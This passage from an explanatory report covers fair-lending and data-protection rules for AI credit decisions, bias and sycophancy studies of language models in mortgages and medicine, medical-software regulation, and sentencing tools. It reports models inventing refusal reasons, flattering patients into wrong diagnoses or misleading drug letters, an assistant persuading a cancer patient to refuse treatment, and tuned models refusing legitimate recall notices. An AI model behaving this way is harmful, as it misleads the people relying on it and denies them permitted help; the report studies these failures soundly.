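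The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. A compliance manual that cites either one as current is out of date, but the duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Lenders and applicants have lost only the agency's published view of how the duty applies to AI. Better Markets (2026), a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants regulators to enforce the requirement and reject complexity as an excuse.

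The rules on discrimination have changed more. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, whether or not the lender intended this. For example, a model that favours formal prose may approve fewer people from a group whose members tend to write differently. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that removed the "effects test" for disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency had never before taken the position that ECOA doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

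Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that courts may still read the Act differently. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. Deliberately treating applicants differently because of race remains illegal under both Acts. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, identifies two other major changes in the new rule, which concern lenders that discourage people from applying and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but neither change affects the duty to give reasons.

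A lender that can rerun its model can use a matched test to check whether a name or neighbourhood changes the advice, but an applicant has only one letter and no access to the model. Better Markets' argument that disparate-impact analysis is often the only way to detect discrimination through neutral-looking data is therefore too strong for such a lender, though much closer to the truth for an applicant.

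### What happened when language models judged mortgages

The best-known test of language models in lending comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024). Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, varying only the applicant's stated race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They then had GPT-4 Turbo recommend whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

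| Signal and instruction | Approval gap against Black applicants (percentage points) | Extra interest (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Race stated, with an instruction to use no bias | No clear gap | 0.14 |
| Name suggests race | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City suggests race | No clear gap | 0.06 |

Bowen and colleagues compared the effect of race in the first row with the effect of credit scores. A 61-point rise in the score increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so describing an applicant as Black lowered approvals about as much as taking 120 points off a White applicant's score. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the effect of race was equivalent to about 52 points on average. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of the applications that described the applicant as Black, but for nearly all that described the applicant as White.

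The gaps were wider for weaker applications. With a credit score of 654, a Black applicant was 13.3 percentage points less likely to be approved than a White applicant and faced an interest rate about 0.47 percentage points higher. On an average loan of $334,000, that would cost around $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years. In a separate sample of 1,000 approved loans, Black borrowers were about as likely as White borrowers to fall behind on payments, so the researchers found no sign that the higher interest rates reflected a difference in risk.

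Lenders may not use race in underwriting, so the first row shows how a model responds to information it shouldn't normally have. The rows for names and cities are closer to real lending, and their gaps are much smaller. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. In the hiring and lending tests in the previous sections, some later models favoured minority applicants instead, so a bank should use this experiment's design to measure the gap in its own model.

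Surprisingly, the instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest gap by about 60%. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law cut the approval gap by about 70% and the interest gap by about 30%.

A newer experiment gives less reason to rely on instructions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and made a second version of each by substituting figures from a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Four small open models judged both versions and had to choose from the nine standard reasons that US mortgage lenders report for refusals, so the study is unusually relevant to the letter an applicant receives.

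Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest gap, refusing 54.7% of New York applications when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 34.0% of the same applications when it was White. Mistral 7B showed almost no difference in its decisions, but where it refused both versions of those New York applications, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic neighbourhoods and 2.56 for the White ones. It included "Other" among the reasons in 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood refusals and 7.7% of the White-neighbourhood ones.

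A bank that checked only approval rates would have cleared Mistral, but its applicants from Hispanic neighbourhoods would still have received longer lists of faults and, far more often, a reason they couldn't act on. An unexplained "Other" is also hard to reconcile with Regulation B's requirement that lenders give specific reasons.

Some of the reasons had no basis in the file. A Llama model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for the minority version in 7 of 15 combinations of state and group, although the prompt contained no credit history. Three models cited collateral more often for the minority version in several combinations, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. Specific but false reasons like these would put a refusal letter in breach.

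Agarwal and colleagues also tried three instructions meant to reduce bias. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average refusal gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen 2.5 7B to comply with ECOA raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. The ECOA instruction also made the reasons vaguer. Across all four models, the models gave "Other" as a reason significantly more often for the minority version in 35 of 60 combinations, up from 20.

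The two experiments' results may differ because of where the instruction was placed. Bowen and colleagues put it directly before each question, while Agarwal and colleagues put it in the standing instructions. Agarwal and colleagues also used a different chat format from the one the models were trained on, which may have weakened the instruction's effect. Their prompts omitted credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full file. The neighbourhood's relative income could also differ slightly between versions, so race may not account for the whole gap. A bank can't assume from either result that its own instruction works, but it can run the same files with and without the instruction and compare the decisions and the reasons.

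### What bank supervisors check

US bank regulators supervise the models as well as the refusal letters. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. Model risk is the danger that a bank will lose money or harm customers by relying on a faulty model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new text as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what the agencies rescinded, including the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

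The revised guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. It therefore covers a bank's conventional scoring model but not a language model that advises on the same loan. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, banks must still apply their general risk management to the excluded systems, and the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

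Opinions differ on whether the exclusion was wise. An article in American Banker defends the OCC for removing a framework built for statistical models that give the same answer every time, but argues that the danger is in not replacing it. Better Markets called in August for the agencies to reverse the exclusion, which it said left banks to govern their riskiest and least understood systems themselves.

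The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The US government now uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, and the framework covers ordinary language models in uses that include credit decisions. It gives examiners 16 topics to consider, such as a system's purpose, human oversight, testing and outside vendors. Examiners should look at the consequences of a failure more than at the sophistication of the technology. In the OCC's own example, a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

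The OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it and that it contains no enforceable standards. An examiner can use it to decide what to ask about a refused applicant's file, but the bank's obligation to answer that applicant still comes from ECOA.

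Better Markets responded on 23 November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), it complained that the framework doesn't address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, omits the ultimate responsibility of boards and senior managers, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

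Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the first two complaints are partly right. The framework states that complex systems can make an outcome harder to explain and lists steps that boards "may" take, such as naming accountable executives, but it requires neither an explanation nor these steps. The third complaint also has some support. Banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, though setting one is among the steps suggested for boards.

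### What an EU applicant can ask for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of credit. A lender may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. Where the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets the applicant request the personal data the lender holds about them and, for such automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

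Article 22 does not apply if the loan officer truly makes the decision, but the officer's signature alone may not be enough to establish that. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank would be in a weak position if its officer accepted nearly all of the model's recommendations.

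The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and a federal court later found that it still hadn't explained enough. When the Vienna city administration declined to enforce that ruling, the woman went to a Vienna court, which referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

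The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

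That suggestion fits the bank's counterfactual test closely. An EU explanation of the same refusal could read: "An automated system assessed your income, debts and work record and advised us to refuse. Your debt payments, at 46% of your income, counted most. At 36%, with everything else unchanged, it would probably have advised us to approve the loan." An American letter doesn't have to include the last sentence, which explains how the debt payments affected the system's advice.

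Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company can't withhold information merely by calling it secret, and that national law can't make it a general rule to deny access to trade secrets. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see.

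An applicant first has to know whom to ask. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* describes two decisions that Italy's data protection authority adopted on 7 October 2026. An employee of Poste Italiane had applied through a portal for a loan under the post office's brand, but Deutsche Bank was the lender and decided the application. According to the bank, applicants received only the outcome, through Poste, while the credit analysis stayed between the two companies. The bank could use a free-text field to tell Poste why it had refused.

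The authority fined Poste €48,000 and Deutsche Bank €33,000. It found that each company was independently responsible for the applicant's data, and that each should have named the other as a recipient in its privacy notice. It didn't find that a machine had made the decision, and it didn't rule on Articles 15 or 22 or on the quality of the reasons. Its findings still matter to a refused applicant seeking an explanation, because one who knows only about Poste will send the request to a company that didn't make the decision and may hold only part of the file.

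### When Article 86 of the AI Act applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A person can claim this right from the deployer, here the bank, when a decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system and seriously harms their interests. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so the person could still claim an explanation if a loan officer was involved.

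The start date of Article 86 is open to dispute. In 2026 the EU postponed most duties for listed high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the parts of Chapter III that define high-risk systems and set the duties of those who build and use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and a bank can argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the definition takes effect. An applicant can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk systems and that legislators could have postponed that article too. The applicant's reading fits the wording better, but the bank can still raise its objection until the definition takes effect on 2 December 2027.

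Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. An applicant whose refusal was fully automated would therefore use Article 15 of the GDPR. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, whose national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers more cases. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a review and for a person to explain the assessment clearly, including the logic involved. For a personal loan like the one in the example, the directive may matter more in practice than the better-known Articles 15 and 86.

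### Whether the duties reach the human feedback

Suppose the developer opens its records to an auditor, who finds out why the model treats employment gaps so severely. Annotators had preferred strict-sounding answers 60% of the time, and tuning had turned this preference into a strong tendency in the model. Would the bank have to tell the refused applicant about this?

In the US, a lender almost certainly doesn't have to tell a refused applicant about the annotators' preference for strictness. The duty to explain covers the factors the lender considered, and under the commentary, the lender need not explain why a factor counted. The gap in the applicant's file was such a factor, and the annotators' preference only helps explain why it mattered.

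Feedback can still create a factor that the letter has to mention. If annotators had taught the model to favour good writing, and rewriting the applicant's personal statement in polished prose raised approvals from 12 to 60 in 100, the applicant's writing would be one of the principal reasons for the refusal. The bank couldn't leave it out just because it was embarrassing, any more than it could leave out the age of a car that had counted against the applicant. Few banks would want to send that letter, so the duty to disclose it would be most useful before any refusal, as a strong reason to find and remove the model's bias towards good writing.

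EU law leaves more room for argument. On a narrow reading of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the applicant can learn only which of her data the bank used and how they affected the result. The Court required an explanation of the procedure and principles applied in using a person's own data, and the preference labels record other people's judgements of other answers. Many developers collected these labels years before the application. The Court also required the explanation to be concise, which a history of the model's training would not be.

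A wider reading starts from the words "principles actually applied". If the model treats every gap of more than six months as a warning sign, whatever the cause, it applied that principle to her file. Telling her only that her gap counted would leave the principle out. The purpose of the right supports this reading, because she needs the information to contest the decision. Contestability distinguishes disputing an error in the figures from disputing the standard itself. Someone who spent eight months caring for a dying parent has no error to correct. She objects to the standard, and she can't do so properly without knowing what it is.

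The wide reading is more persuasive, but it covers the principle and not necessarily its origin. The applicant can contest a rule about employment gaps without knowing who taught it to the model. The best argument for explaining the origin too is that it could show the rule to be arbitrary, since a lender would struggle to defend a standard based on strangers' preference for a strict tone rather than evidence about repayment. But she may be able to make that point without the labels, by asking the bank to justify the rule. If the bank has no repayment data to support it, the 60:40 split would add little to her case.

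Even an applicant who won on the wide reading would have trouble getting the annotators' labels, because her claim is against the bank and the developer holds them. The bank could test for the principle by varying the length and cause of the gap across many files, but it couldn't disclose labels it had never received. If it did obtain them, the developer would probably claim they were trade secrets, and an authority or court would have to weigh that claim.

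Regulators may be able to learn more about the human feedback than applicants can. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of listed high-risk systems to keep technical documentation that covers where the training data came from and, where relevant, how people labelled it. Authorities can demand these documents, but Article 86 doesn't entitle the applicant to them. A bank that adapts a general-purpose model to assess creditworthiness may itself become the provider under the Act, and would then have to document a model that another company trained. It should negotiate for that information before signing, while it can still choose another supplier.

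## Checking medical advice and coverage decisions

A bank that refuses a loan sends one letter, and the law specifies what it must contain. In health care, a model's output can go directly to a patient, to a clinician, or to an insurer deciding whether to pay for treatment. The patient's explanation and the chance that someone catches a mistake depend on who receives the output.

| Use | Who sees the output | Who can overrule it | What explanation the patient receives |
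|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to patients | The patient, often alone | The patient | Whatever the model writes |
| Support for clinicians | The clinician | The clinician | The clinician's account, which may not mention the model |
| Coverage decisions | The insurer's staff | A medical reviewer, then whoever hears an appeal | Written reasons for a denial |

Patients who get advice directly from an AI system are freer than anyone else to reject it, but they usually have the least knowledge for judging it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from 2025 in which an AI system persuaded an elderly man with leukaemia that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study that the AI had cited and misdescribed. Both contradicted the AI, but the man still refused treatment.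 He relented too late and died of the cancer.

Advice can also contradict its explanation. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers wrote 60 scenarios, had three physicians set the correct urgency for each, and ran each under 16 conditions, such as someone playing down the symptoms. The tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. In one asthma case, its explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure, yet it advised waiting. Checking the facts in that explanation would not have caught the error, because they were correct but didn't support the advice.

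### Letters about drugs that are the same

Sycophancy is a particular risk in medicine because patients often start from a mistaken belief. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested five models on requests with a false premise. For each of 50 drugs, they asked for a persuasive letter warning people that the brand-name version had new side effects and telling them to take the generic instead. The two versions are the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen are, so the letter would mislead readers. The models had the information to recognize this, since they had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly in earlier tests.

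The researchers then added two hints to the prompt, that the model could refuse and that it should first recall how the two drugs were related.

| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | at least 66% |

On its own, permission to refuse raised refusals above 60% in GPT-4 and GPT-4o but barely affected the Llama models. With both hints, Llama 3 8B mostly refused without identifying the error, so a patient would learn nothing about the drugs.

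Further tuning worked better. Chen and colleagues trained two of the models on 300 examples of well-explained refusals, then tested them on cancer drugs not in the examples. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 30% to 99%. GPT-4o mini gave the right reason in 79% of its answers. Both models also got better at spotting false distinctions between a writer and their pseudonym, so they had learned something more general than a list of drugs.

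But the tuned models also refused some legitimate requests. Of 20 such requests, half of them based on real drug-safety recalls, GPT-4o mini carried out 15 and Llama 3 8B carried out 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance, though it might not be acceptable to a hospital that needs to send out a real recall notice.

### What could cause the agreement

Human feedback could produce this behaviour. An annotator who doesn't know that Tylenol is acetaminophen will probably prefer an answer that does what the user asked to one that declines. Tuning could then amplify even a modest majority preference for such answers. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants and thought it probably came from how developers train them. The paper gives the example of a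 patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A model that adopts the patient's framing may list unlikely routes of infection in a soothing tone, and so reinforce the fear that treatment is meant to weaken.

The drug experiment can't confirm this cause because Chen and colleagues tested only tuned models, without comparing them to the base models or to versions tuned on different labels. Training on written instructions also teaches a model to produce the letter it is asked for, even if no annotator rewarded agreement. Some failures may have had less to do with pleasing the user than with not applying a known fact, which would explain why a reminder helped. A developer could separate these explanations by running the same 50 requests through its model before and after preference training. The success of the 300 examples doesn't establish the cause, because a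 remedy can work without reversing it.

### When the patient insists

Current models do better than those five older ones but are still susceptible. Manoranjan and colleagues gave nine models 1,391 cases written in the first person, and each model ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then spent three turns insisting on a particular diagnosis without adding any symptoms. When that diagnosis was wrong, the models ranked it first in 23.2% of conversations on average.

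When the patient proposed a plausible alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient proposed a made-up disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it and GPT-5.6 Luna did in 2.8% of conversations. Gemma 3 27B, an older open model, adopted the made-up disease half the time. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, still adopted it in 26.2% of conversations.

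Agreeableness explains only part of this. When the patient suggested a plausible alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to one the patient had not suggested. A patient who expressed mild doubt without naming a diagnosis caused more changes than most of the patients who named one. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since even strong models get about half of the harder set of cases wrong. Still, a patient or doctor who wants an independent opinion should describe the symptoms in a new conversation before mentioning any suspicion.

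Clinicians face a similar problem when a record contains a mistake, because a model may accept it. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, inserted one invented medical detail into ordinary cases. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Adding a cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

### Emergency cases with different patient labels

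The same research group had already tested how a description of the patient changes the advice, in a *Nature Medicine* study that gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 different social and demographic backgrounds. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, nine models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and recommended no further tests more often for those labelled as low-income. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health evaluation. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the largest reported effect was in mental health, where LGBTQIA+ labels raised recommendations for an assessment roughly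 six- to sevenfold.

GPT-5 did no better when Omar and colleagues repeated the test with 500 cases. It recommended mental-health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. A model that gives the same answer whatever brought the patient to the emergency department is responding to the label, even though a doctor might have grounds to ask about mental health more often in a group with higher rates of depression.

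Instructing a model to be fair does not reliably help. UCSF CODEX reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) tested 47 models and found that an instruction meant to improve equity made them add traits the case had not mentioned. This happened 49% of the time in the leading commercial models and 19% of the time in models with extra medical training. In a small share of cases, the instruction also turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

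### Race and sex in the tests of 2026

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave five models 9,346 pairs of emergency cases drawn from a Boston hospital's records, with each pair identical except for the patient's gender and first name. GPT-4.1 Nano assigned the two versions different urgency levels in 9.9% of pairs, and Nemotron 3 Super did so in 43.8%. Nemotron rated the woman's case more urgent about as often as the man's, so its differences were mostly a sign of instability. But DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated the urgency of the woman's case about twice as often as the man's.

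Removing the name, age and gender cut Gemini 3 Flash's rate of changes from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when it received an identical case twice. It also eliminated DeepSeek's tilt, but restoring the patient's age brought part of the tilt back. A doctor assessing chest pain needs to know whether the patient is 25 or 75, so a hospital can't fix this simply by hiding all three details.

The same researchers got a reassuring result for pain, which doctors have long undertreated in minority patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models on 56 cases, indicating race and sex either directly or through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence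 on opioids is weaker, because the researchers could not rule out gaps of around 20 percentage points in the first part of the study.

This doesn't refute the *Nature Medicine* study, whose most striking effects involved sexuality, housing and income. The pain study varied none of these.

It did find large differences between models. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 705 dental X-rays. Race and sex labels shifted the recommendations of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by less than 6% of one step on the rating scales, but the three models agreed on the diagnosis only slightly more often than chance. A patient's treatment may therefore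 depend more on which model the hospital bought than on the patient's race, and comparing groups within one hospital would not reveal this.

A hospital planning its own test can learn from two problems Young and Matthews had. Their pilot cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two models copied that number every time, so bias could not appear in their ratings. Another model, Ministral 3, gave different pain ratings in 35% of comparisons between repeated runs of the same prompt. Like the bank, the hospital therefore needs to run unchanged files twice as a control.

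### Criteria written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, records the reasons behind doctors' judgments, which a preference label leaves out. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for a good answer and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. A model then checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the highest possible total.

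Suppose a user asks, "My father takes Tylenol for his hip. Can he also take the acetaminophen he bought for his cold?" The criteria and answers below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the two are the same drug | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Warns that taking both could exceed the safe dose | 8 | Met | Not met |
| Asks how much he has already taken | 5 | Not met | Met |
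| Uses plain language | 2 | Met | Met |
| States that he can safely take both | −9 | Not met | Met |

The highest possible total is 25. Answer A earns 10 + 8 + 2 = 20 points, or 80%. Answer B earns 5 + 2 − 9 = −2 points, or −8%. A preference label would show only that A won, but the criteria let an auditor see that its 22-point lead consists of 27 points from the drug facts and B's dangerous reassurance, minus 5 for B's useful question. A pharmacist who disagrees can point to the exact criterion they dispute.

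The weights are still judgements, and a total can hide a fatal error. An answer that met all five criteria, including the last, would score 16 out of 25, or 64%, even though it told the user that the combination was safe. ChatGPT Health's asthma advice similarly gave the right warning signs and then the wrong instruction. A hospital should therefore require every answer to meet some criteria, whatever its total. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* makes a related point about HealthBench results, where models' worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average.

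Doctors also disagree about which criteria belong on the list and whether an answer meets them. One HealthBench subset uses 34 criteria that physicians endorsed by consensus. This makes the standard easier to defend but leaves out matters on which competent doctors differ. Recording each physician's verdict separately would preserve those differences for an auditor.

### US rules for clinical software

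The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but since 2016 a federal law has exempted software that supports clinicians if it meets four criteria. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, so a product that read dental X-rays would not qualify. Another requires that the software be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that clinicians don't rely primarily on them, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Software that advises patients or caregivers generally counts as a device, according to the training organisation CITI Program.

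FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced the 2022 version on 6 January, gives the agency's current reading of these criteria. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA issued the new version without seeking public comment, and that it doesn't specifically mention AI even though the agency's commissioner presented it as a boost to AI innovation.

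The model's stated reasons are a weak basis for an independent review because they may not reflect how it reached its recommendation. The evidence is more useful to a clinician. If a model recommends a lower dose because a patient's kidneys are failing, the screen could show the latest blood result beside the relevant dosing table, and the doctor could reach the same conclusion without trusting the model. However, the legal test concerns what the software is intended to make possible, and a doctor with 15 patients waiting may not check the evidence.

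Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified health-record software to give users standard information about the predictive tools they supply, including their purpose, training data and testing. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing much of this requirement, so a hospital should check its current status before relying on it. The rule doesn't specifically require information about preference labels, and a hospital that buys a model from another supplier may have to negotiate for even the basic facts.

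The anti-discrimination rule, adopted in 2024, applies to health programmes that receive federal money. Its duties for decision tools took effect in May 2025. Hospitals and insurers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient-care tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Identifying the inputs is straightforward for a conventional risk score, which has a fixed list of them. A language model takes the entire note as input, including the patient's name and perhaps a remark about a husband or a shelter, so the hospital has to vary those details and see how the output changes.

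### When an insurer refuses to pay

In a coverage decision, a doctor has usually already recommended the treatment, and the insurer's model may not have been designed to give medical advice. Suppose a model predicts from past cases that a woman recovering from hip surgery will need 14 days in a rehabilitation centre, but on day 14 she still can't climb the stairs to her flat.

If she has a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that provides federal health benefits mainly to older people, the insurer must base its decision on her own condition. It can use the prediction as an aid, but can't stop paying just because the predicted period has ended. A physician or another qualified professional must also review any denial based on medical necessity. California has had a similar rule since January 2025 for the health insurers it regulates, which can't let software itself deny, delay or reduce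 care on those grounds.

A letter stating that a patient's stay "exceeds the expected duration" would give her nothing to dispute. A better one would read: "Your therapist's latest note records that you can climb a flight of stairs without help, which meets our criteria for care at home." If the note is wrong, she and her doctor would know what to correct on appeal.

As with the loan officer, a reviewer's signature is weak evidence of a real review. The insurer can test whether reviewers are exercising their own judgment by hiding the model's recommendation from them in a random half of the cases where it recommends denial. If reviewers deny 40% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 85% after seeing it, the recommendation is changing many of their decisions. The experiment wouldn't show which decisions were medically right, so other clinicians would need to examine a sample from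 each group.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each decision. The company Doctronic uses the system for patients with chronic conditions under a 12-month agreement, which Deseret News (2026) reported in January. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the renewals as routine work based on guidelines. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Physicians review the output for the first 250 patients, and the system escalates some cases automatically.

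Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, all from that supervised phase. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They therefore disagreed with about six or seven renewals per 100 requests. Some of these disagreements may have been minor, but without physician review such renewals could go through. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic's launch claim of 99% agreement concerned treatment plans, so it can't be compared with the 91%.

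Agreement between the physician and the system also means less if both have the same incomplete information. A patient may not know that a recent blood test makes a drug unsafe, and a reviewer who sees only the patient's answers would miss it too. In May the state considered requiring access to patients' existing health records as a condition of the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of access against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair for judging the pilot as a whole, but it doesn't help a patient whose record contained a warning the reviewer never saw.

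The pharmacist is the last professional who might catch a mistake in a prescription. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* asks how a pharmacist's duty to check prescriptions applies when an AI system approved the renewal, and whether pharmacies will be able to tell that it did. A patient harmed by a renewed drug would also need to know that software had approved the renewal before they could ask what answers it received, which version ran and what rule it applied.

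## Using model outputs in courts, policing and sentencing

Defendants can't refuse a sentence the way patients can ignore a model's advice, so courts owe people a fair procedure as well as a sound result. When a model has contributed to a decision, the person affected needs notice of its use, reasons for the result, and a real chance to dispute both the facts and the method. Notice comes first because people are unlikely to request a model's records if they don't know it was used.

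### The COMPAS score and State v. Loomis

American courts faced these questions a decade ago with a simpler tool. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year sentence because the judge had cited a report from COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether someone will reoffend. Prosecutors said he drove the car in a drive-by shooting, while Loomis said he drove it only afterwards, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. COMPAS compared him with a group of similar people and rated him a high risk.

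Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (2016) describes a 137-question test on topics including criminal history, age, work, education, drug use and beliefs. Loomis, the defendant, knew about the score and could point out wrong answers about himself. But he couldn't challenge the method, because the company, Northpointe, would not reveal how it calculated the score from the answers. He also objected that the method took gender into account.

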